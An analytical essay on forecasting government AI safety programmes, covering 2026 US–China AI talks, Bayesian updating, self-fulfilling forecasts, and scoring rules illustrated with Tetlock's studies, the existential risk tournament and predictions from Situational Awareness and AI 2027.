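The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. On 13 September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose the race with China. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

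In Kingdon's terms, officials now took the problem seriously, but the other two conditions were missing. Senators were working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic risks but had not published any text, and the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. The president and the speaker both opposed acting quickly. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence followed on 23 September but had no realistic prospect of passing.

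Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington the same day. When it ended, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' announcements, as given in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also differed slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, which would meet again by November, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it. Judges could have resolved a strictly worded forecasting question differently depending on which statement they read.

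### The November talks

China and the US held a first round of AI talks in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters that technical conversations had taken place but that there was nothing to announce. He called the subject "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

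Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be free to take major military action by itself. The reported agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

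The second round of the officials' dialogue was a separate event. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gives its date as 27 November and says both sides had confirmed it. In early December it was still unclear whether the officials had met that day, let alone what they had decided. A forecast of "US–China talks on AI in November" could be counted as correct because of the Shenzhen meeting, but a forecast about the second round of the dialogue could not yet be judged. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

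### Fast politics or cheap talk

These events may show that alarm can change politics very quickly. Six days after Coxon resigned, the president was responding to demands for AI guardrails, and by the end of the month he had signed an accord with the AI companies and agreed to an incident channel with China. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, says that the prospects for cooperation are better than a few months earlier and that the policy window is open. It calls for the two countries to define a "major risk" together, then agree which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. Consequences for failing to report would be a first step towards a binding agreement.

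Alternatively, the alarm may have produced talk without commitment. The dialogue is weak evidence of the alarm's effect because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start one, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported at the time. The alarm may have brought the dialogue forward or added the incident channel, but it can't have caused an agreement made four months earlier. The channel also lacks detail. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

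So far the second reading fits the record better. Politicians' attention changed in days, but nobody accepted a new legal obligation. But it is too early to conclude that nobody will. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez, a law would arrive in February 2028, so the lack of one in December 2026 should hardly lower a forecast.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the autumn's diplomacy should raise it. Suppose a forecaster had given a coordinated safety programme a 10% chance by the end of 2031. If one is on its way, talks like these might have had a 60% chance of happening by now. If none is, they might still have had a 40% chance, because governments often agree to talk. The new probability is then

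0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. A binding pledge to limit training would be far more informative. If it had a 10% chance of appearing in a world where a programme is coming and a 1% chance in a world where none is, it would raise the same forecast to 53%. The inputs are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a friendly summit as if it were a treaty.

### Programmes that nobody can see

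A forecaster outside the government would have had no chance of discovering the Manhattan Project. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for almost three months. As a senator investigating military spending, he had asked about one of the project's plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter.

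A government-led project to build powerful AI could have similar reasons for secrecy. A coordinated safety programme has fewer reasons, because companies must know the rules that bind them, and a treaty reassures a rival only if the rival knows what the inspectors found. Some of the programme's work could still be classified, as the American test of models' hacking abilities already is.

A year without a leak is evidence against a secret project, and the evidence is stronger if a leak would have been likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that such a project exists and that, if it does, it has a 50% chance of staying hidden each year. After one year of silence, the probability that it exists falls to about 5%, and after two years to just under 3%. If the project had a 90% chance of staying hidden each year, two silent years would lower the probability only to about 8%.

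Indirect signs can help reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Similar signs today might include well-known AI researchers leaving a company without naming a new employer, or a large order of chips with no obvious customer. Such signs are weaker evidence now than in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret and build huge data centres for ordinary business.

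Secrecy can also make the chance that a programme exists higher than the chance that a forecasting question settles as "yes", because the draft question on a coordinated safety programme relies on public documents and press reports. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an open programme by the end of 2031 and a further 4% chance of only a secret one. If a quarter of secret programmes would come to light before the judges decide, the question has a 9% chance of settling as "yes", though the chance that a programme exists is 12%. A forecaster should publish both numbers, because the forecast should be scored on the 9%, while a foundation deciding whether to prepare for a programme needs the 12%.

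### When one person decides

Trump's position in these months was hard to determine. He dismissed guardrails on 14 September and signed the companies' accord about two weeks later. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. A forecaster who adjusted an estimate after every remark would have raised and lowered it repeatedly and ended roughly where they began. Actions that require some sacrifice from a leader, such as asking Congress for money or accepting inspections, are better evidence than remarks.

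Relations between the two countries also depend on personal rapport. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant this as reassurance, but an arrangement that works only while two particular men hold office could end when either leaves.

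Forecasters can deal with this by giving a separate probability for each likely leader. The earlier vote-counting example assumed a 20% chance that a programme would start between January 2029 and the end of 2031 if none had started before. The invented numbers below show how a forecaster might reach that figure.

| President from January 2029 | Chance of such a president | Chance of a programme under them | Contribution to the total |
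|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned on strict AI rules | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Has other priorities | 45% | 15% | 6.8% |
| Opposes regulation | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Any president | 100% | | 20.5% |

On election night in November 2028, the forecast would jump from about 20% to 50%, 15% or 4%, even if the forecaster had made no mistake. The table also helps when two people disagree. If one says 10% and the other says 30%, they may differ only about who will win the election, which polls can help to settle. China has no such election, and Xi has no term limit, but the Communist Party congress expected in 2027 is an obvious date at which to divide a forecast about an agreement.

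The 50% in the first row is the chance of a programme if that candidate wins, which may differ from the effect of electing them. Voters might choose a president who promises strict AI rules because a serious accident happened in 2028, and the accident would have made a programme more likely whoever won. If half of these candidates' victories would follow an accident, and the chance of a programme is 70% with an accident and 30% without one, the average is 50%. But if a campaign group helped such a candidate win without an accident, the chance of a programme would be only 30%. The 50% is therefore enough for predicting what will happen, but anyone trying to influence the election needs to know how much difference the president makes.

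### Forecasts that change the odds

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Some people fear that talk of an imminent American project will work this way by prompting rival ones. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites, among other prominent predictions, Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. If Chinese officials responded by starting their own project, American officials could use it to justify an American one.

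An honest forecast can help start a race, as happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build such a bomb. The warning was reasonable given what Einstein knew. Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort, although by 1942 the German army had given up on an industrial-scale attempt. News of American and British work then helped persuade Stalin to start a programme.

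Predictions can defeat themselves too. A widely reported 80% chance that Congress will pass a strict AI law would give companies a reason to spend more on lobbying against it, and its supporters a reason to do less. A low forecast can discourage people from trying. Speaker Johnson used a prediction, "We will lose the race to China", to argue against emergency legislation.

Many people who publish predictions about AI policy want to influence it. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Plan A was written in the hope that governments would imitate its scenario. That doesn't make it dishonest, and its own odds of 3–15% are low for a piece of advocacy. But a forecaster should be careful about counting such statements as independent evidence that politics is changing. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White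 House adviser on AI, questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that warn about AI. Coxon called the resignation a personal decision. If several warnings did come from one campaign, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to several, even if all were true.

A forecast that influences events can still be accurate. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that if people's reaction to a published forecast changes smoothly with its value, at least one value will remain correct after publication. Suppose a safety law has a 10% chance if forecasters publish a figure of zero, and each ten points they add to the figure raise the true chance by three points. If they publish p, the true chance is 0.10 + 0.3p. Publishing 10% would make the chance 13%, so the forecast would be too low. The value that stays correct solves

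p = 0.10 + 0.3p,

which gives p = 0.10 / 0.7, or about 14%.

Sometimes more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose officials ignore any forecast below 40%, which leaves a programme with a 10% chance, but start preparing for one if the forecast is higher, which raises the chance to 70%. Either 10% or 70% would then be perfectly calibrated if published, so a forecaster's record could not help in choosing between them. The choice would be political, and the honest course would be to publish both numbers and explain why they differ.

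Most forecasts have too few readers to influence events much, and nobody knows how large the effect is for AI policy, but the precautions take little effort. A panel can record its estimates privately before deciding what to publish, so that it can at least check whether worries about the audience changed the number. It can also state what the estimate assumes about how other people will react. A foundation considering a large campaign for a safety law should ask for two probabilities, one with the campaign and one without, because it can't tell from a single forecast that already includes the campaign whether its money would make a difference.

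The IAPS workshop's 34% estimate is much less provocative than announcing a project by 2028, but even it might give a cautious planner in Beijing enough reason to start a Chinese project.

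## Scoring judgements of political feasibility

Nobody can say yet whether the IAPS workshop's 34% was a good estimate. Even once AIR-10 exists, a single yes or no cannot rule out any forecast other than 0% or 100%. Forecasters can still build a record on other questions, and psychologists have studied for about forty years how much can be learned from such records.

### Two scoring rules

For a single forecast, the Brier score is

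(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower scores are again better. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 80% scores 1.61 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.36.

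Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a Senate aide privately gives a bill a 30% chance of passing but says 10% to please a boss who hates it. The aide's expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25. Saying 30% would lower it to 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster had dismissed. If a coordinated safety programme starts, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, only slightly worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic scores are 4.61 and 2.30, and a forecast of 0% would score infinity. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends the logarithmic score when the worst mistake is to miss a catastrophe. That score also suits forecasts of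 safety programmes, because a foundation might reasonably ignore a 1% chance of one but prepare for a 10% chance.

An average Brier score combines two skills. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI bills become law. An analyst who gives every bill a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a promising bill from a hopeless one. Her average score is 0.09. A colleague gives 20 of the bills a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 become law. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his average is 0.0675 because he also has *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. (Statisticians often call it "resolution".)

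The general formula separates the two. Group the N forecasts by their stated probability, so that nₖ forecasts say fₖ and a share oₖ of those events happen, and let o be the share of all the events that happen. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + o(1 − o) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)².

The sum on the left is the calibration error, which is zero for both analysts. The middle term, 0.09 here, depends only on the events. The sum on the right is discrimination, which is zero for her and 0.0225 for him.

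### Why one outcome settles so little

If no programme starts by the deadline, a forecaster who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and one who said 20% gets 0.04, which is sixteen times worse. But this outcome is only weak evidence for the first forecast over the second. The first forecaster gave it a 95% chance and the second gave it 80%, so it favours the first by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19 to 1. Anyone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now put 54% on the first and 46% on the second. If a programme did start, that would be stronger evidence, favouring the second forecaster by 4 to 1.

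The logarithmic score measures this evidence directly. The two forecasts score 0.051 and 0.223 when no programme starts, and the difference of 0.172 is the logarithm of 1.19. Adding up these differences over many independent questions shows how strongly the whole record favours one forecaster over the other.

Suppose the two go on disagreeing in the same way, 5% against 20%, about other events, and that 5% is the true rate. The average evidence from each question is

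0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 32 questions. Even then, luck matters a lot. If none of the 32 events happens, the odds in favour of the 5% forecaster are more than 200 to 1. If two happen, the odds are 11 to 1, and if three happen, they are only about 2 to 1. If the 5% forecasts are right, there is about a one in five chance that three or more events happen.

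Those 32 questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI policy rarely are. The outcomes of 32 bills in the same Congress all depend on the same president, Senate majority and public mood. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.1, 32 questions provide about as much information about the underlying rate as 8 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that equivalent above 10. A forecaster who wants a meaningful record therefore needs questions from several countries and years.

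### Political experts and amateurs

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities and comparing them with what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls the resulting study the first large-scale exercise of its kind in geopolitics. The study gathered roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each expert typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and discrimination.

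In Tetlock's research on expert forecasting, experts did little better in their own fields than in other people's. They also had trouble beating simple base rates on changes of leader, economic indicators and changes of policy. Tetlock and colleagues deny that the results show experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as newspapers have often reported. The result on policy changes is the most relevant to a safety programme. Someone with twenty years in Washington may know which senator will object to a bill and still predict whether it will pass no better than someone who has only looked up how often such bills pass.

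The best evidence that political forecasting can improve comes from a contest run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winner, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, in which more than 2,000 volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. After the first year they put the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, into five teams of their own and called them *superforecasters*.

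Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half theirs. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 in the first week of a question and 0.13 in the last, while superforecasters averaged 0.13 and 0.04. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained forecasters were in the last. The superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as it would have if their earlier success had been due to luck alone.

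Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, while people on ordinary teams made 1.6. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, found that the best forecasters updated often, were open-minded and were good at spotting patterns. Frequent updating helps a great deal in the last month before a vote, but much less when a foundation needs an estimate now for an event in 2031.

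*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) repeats the well-known claim that the project beat intelligence analysts who could read classified information. However, the analysts traded in an internal prediction market, while the project combined its forecasts with a carefully tuned formula. That difference may explain much of the gap.

For rare policy events, the choice of questions is a bigger problem than the comparison with spies. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, mostly with deadlines less than a year away. The contest therefore shows that some people can tell 30% from 50%, but it provides almost no evidence on whether anyone can tell 1% from 5%, as the disagreement over a US–China treaty requires. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty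 Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are unusually clear-cut, and that superforecasters are a tiny share of a group of volunteers.

An unlikely event can upset the rankings, as happened with one question from September 2011. The forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or an official by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A forecaster who slowly lowered the chance of an AI safety law during 2027 would also score badly if it passed in December, even though lowering the estimate was reasonable.

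### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Tetlock had also put some much longer-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could check the answers. They restricted the study to slow-moving subjects, where between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, because nobody could be expected to forecast something like the name of the US president that far ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated which of 21 countries and other actors would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and 40 more about borders and secession. They gave cumulative probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

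The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows what someone would have scored by always stating the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
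| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% to cases in which it did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so their higher forecasts did not simply reflect a tendency to predict proliferation. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage.

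This evidence is encouraging, but there is very little of it. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on three judgements. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 4%.

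Forecasting a coordinated safety programme is probably more like forecasting a border change than forecasting whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons. A country needs reactors or centrifuges for years before it can build nuclear weapons, and specialists know what to look for. A border can change because a few leaders decide to change it, and a safety programme also depends mainly on the decisions of a few leaders. Some of the groundwork would be visible, including new inspectors and monitoring hardware, but in Plan A most of this would come after the political decision. Expertise in AI policy may therefore give a forecaster no advantage in predicting when politicians will act.

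The study also asked in 1997 about the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year questions of about 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this must happen whenever experts dismiss a danger more firmly than the public does and the danger then occurs. The same is true of welcome surprises. If insiders in Washington are the people most certain that no safety programme is coming, they will have the best forecasting record until one starts.

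### The existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the study whose subject is closest to AI policy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months, in four stages, forecasting threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters at the start and at the end, especially about AI.

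When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own field, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

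Rules like "nothing will change" score well when events are rare. If 5% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 0% chance averages a Brier score of 0.05, and someone who correctly says 5% averages 0.0475, which is only slightly better. A low average score on rare policy questions is therefore poor evidence of insight unless the forecaster also gave the events that happened a higher chance than the rest.

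The largest errors concerned AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

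None of the resolved questions that the institute describes was about whether a government would pass a law or sign a treaty, so the tournament did not directly test policy forecasts. It is indirectly relevant because anyone who expects governments to act once AI becomes alarming must predict when that will happen, and excellent forecasters were badly wrong about the pace of AI progress.

### Three forecasts about governments and AI

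Very few forecasts of government action on AI have reached their deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with forecasts of AGI's arrival, where too few questions have resolved to measure anyone's calibration. Three well-known forecasts are still worth scoring, partly because they show how much a score depends on the forecaster's wording.

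Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted that a US government AGI project, with a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster, would be under way "by late 26/27/28". In the scenario AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and four co-authors, April 2025), China starts to centralise its AI research in mid-2026, and the Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading AI company by late 2026. In October 2027 of the scenario, the US government and the company set up a joint committee to oversee the company's most powerful system. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would have an AI treaty by 2025.

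| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: "some form of" government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Pending, and possibly unscorable | The deadline is up to two years away, and the essay sets no minimum |
| Aschenbrenner: researchers at a secure site and a trillion-dollar cluster | Pending | Judges could check this, unless the site is secret |
| AI 2027: more Pentagon contracts by late 2026 | Right | Four leading companies won contracts of up to $200 million each in mid-2025 |
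| AI 2027: China begins to centralise its AI research in mid-2026 | Apparently wrong | No merger of its leading companies is public, though early steps could be secret |
| AI 2027: joint oversight committee in October 2027 | Pending | The date has not arrived |
| Metaculus: 1% for a US–China AI treaty by 2025 | Right | There was no treaty |

Aschenbrenner's main claim will be hard to settle even in 2029. He writes that the project need not involve nationalisation and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A supporter could therefore count a large Pentagon contract, or even the Genesis Mission, as enough, while a critic could insist on the secure site. Aschenbrenner also predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. This prediction can't be scored, although the mood in September 2026 fits it rather well.

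Aschenbrenner's essay calls the project "inevitable" but gives no probability, which makes the forecast harder to score fairly. If "inevitable" means 95%, the logarithmic score (lower is better) will be 0.05 if the project appears and 3.0 if it doesn't. If he privately meant 60%, the score if it doesn't appear would be 0.92, and a reader can't tell which probability to use. Old forecasts often have this defect. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, cites a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, but nobody stated a margin of error, so it is unclear whether to count the prediction as correct.

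AI 2027 is difficult to score for a different reason. It describes one path in detail, and not every step was expected to happen on its stated date. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that events were going roughly as the scenario described but that governance was somewhat better than expected. In the scenario the leading company more or less captured the administration, whereas the real administration had proved readier to confront AI companies. Kokotajlo was scoring his own work, so his assessment deserves some caution, but he had little reason to invent a mistake. If political events are running as late as AI progress, which the AI Futures Project puts at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the joint committee would be due in 2028. Its absence in October 2027 would then show that the date was wrong but would be only mild evidence against the idea.

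The 1% forecast on Metaculus was right, but that is very weak evidence of good judgement. It came from a conditional question on which 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it didn't. The condition was met, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the 5% one. A forecaster who had said 5% under the condition that was met would have scored only slightly worse, because the absence of a treaty favours 1% over 5% by only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1.

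Forecasters on the larger Metaculus question about the same treaty did about equally well. Their "baseline score" for the 2025 deadline was 98.2. For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over time, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A score of 98.2 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for a treaty. The later deadlines, which are the ones that matter, have not yet resolved. In July 2025, forecasters on the same question gave a 19% chance of a treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040.

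### Practising on smaller questions

A forecaster can't wait for 32 coordinated safety programmes, but can answer dozens of smaller questions each year that bear on whether one is coming. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones for AGI, and the same approach suits policy. A set of questions for 2027 might include the following.

| Question for 2027 | How it bears on a programme |
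|---|---|
| Will Congress provide at least $100 million for the federal testing centre? | It tests whether lawmakers will pay for safety |
| Will either chamber of Congress pass a bill that lets officials stop a training run? | A programme could qualify through this power alone |
| Will the British government introduce a bill with a power to pause training? | It covers the same power under a different government |
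| Will the US and China publish a shared definition of an AI incident? | A binding duty to report incidents would need one |
| Will the AI companies' new committee publish a criticism of any company? | It tests whether voluntary promises constrain anyone |

The answer to a good proxy question would change the forecast for the programme. Suppose someone gives a programme a 10% chance by the end of 2031 and gives the stopping-power bill a one-in-six chance of passing a chamber. These forecasts are consistent if the programme has a 25% chance when the bill passes a chamber and a 7% chance when it does not, since 0.25/6 + 0.07 × 5/6 = 0.10. Passage would then raise the forecast from 10% to 25%. A meeting of the companies' committee is easy to verify but might move the forecast by less than a percentage point, and a question set made up of such meetings would measure how well forecasters predict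 when meetings will happen.

The evidence needed to answer a question must also still be available at the deadline. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that an official body may later stop measuring something it measures reliably today. Now that the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, a question about how many reports it publishes in 2029 could be impossible to interpret.

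Conditional questions help with decisions as well as with scoring. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have neglected forecasts partly because a figure such as 20% doesn't, on its own, show whether any action would change it. They would rather ask how a forecast differs between one policy and another. For a safety programme, that might mean asking how likely a US–China inspection agreement is if Congress has first regulated American companies, and how likely it is if Congress hasn't. Judges can score only the branch that happens, as with TikTok, so a panel needs about twice as many conditional questions to build the same record. The branches can also differ for reasons other than the policy, as they did for a president elected after an accident.

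Forecasters should write down their reasons before they know the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18% chance that North Korea's government will survive the next ten years and get the bomb. One thinks survival is only 20% likely but a bomb, given survival, is 90% likely. The other thinks survival is 90% likely but a bomb, given survival, is only 20% likely. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would have had a Brier score of 0.67. Scoring each step separately would show that the first person misjudged the government's resilience and the second misjudged its ambition. Two people who both give an American safety law an 18% chance could disagree just as much, with one doubting that Congress will ever become alarmed and the other doubting that an alarmed Congress can agree on a bill.

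Training improves forecasts modestly. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of instruction in probability improved Good Judgment forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) put forecasters' overconfidence at about 3 percentage points, which training and teamwork together reduced to 1. Excessive certainty hurt accuracy most. When forecasters in the project said 100% early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

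People become well calibrated when they get quick, unambiguous feedback, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. AI policy experts could get such feedback by forecasting state bills, and a year of this would give them more than a whole career of forecasting treaties. State legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and passed about one in eight. A well-calibrated expert who picks 200 such bills, from many different states, and gives each a 10% chance should see about 20 pass, and between 12 and 28 in most years. If 40 pass, the expert should have put the chances closer to 20%.

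Answers can be checked against one another long before any of them resolves. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, its chance within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance each year should give it a 23% chance over five years and 40% over ten. In the long-range study, most people who began with a chance of 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, but results from one group on one subject aren't enough to show that consistency causes accuracy.

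The treaty forecasts of July 2025 imply a chance of about 4.6% a year until 2030 and about 3% a year afterwards. The drop could reflect a considered view, for instance that the best opportunity for a treaty will come just before AGI arrives, or the usual mistake of raising the cumulative probability too little for later dates. Asking the forecasters for a yearly chance in each period would show which.

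Consistency is only a minimal requirement for a good forecast. Someone who gives a programme a 0.1% chance every year until 2040, and compounds it correctly, has made no logical error, but the estimate may be completely wrong.

### How far a good record carries over

A forecaster's record on smaller questions is clearly useful. Superforecasters stayed ahead from one year to the next, and nuclear specialists who were ahead at five years were still ahead at 25. Atanasov (2023) reports that a group's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how they are asked or how their answers are combined. An organiser with a limited budget should probably spend it on finding forecasters with good records before paying for a more elaborate procedure.

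The evidence is weaker for rarer and more distant events. In the existential risk tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter did not favour high or low estimates, so their accuracy does not help an outsider choose between the two camps. The institute expects a better test in 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves.

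It seems reasonable to trust a forecaster with a good record almost fully on next year's votes in Congress, but only partly on a programme in 2031. A very bad record is a reason to distrust both kinds of forecast, because someone who gave an 80% chance of passing to each of a string of bills that all died in committee misunderstands Congress, and that will affect their longer forecasts too.

The choice of how to weight two competent forecasters matters less than it might appear. Suppose one with an excellent record on proxy questions gives a programme a 20% chance, and one with an average record gives it 5%. Weighting them equally gives 12.5%. Giving the better forecaster four times the weight, as if skill on proxy questions carried over almost completely to this one, gives 17%.
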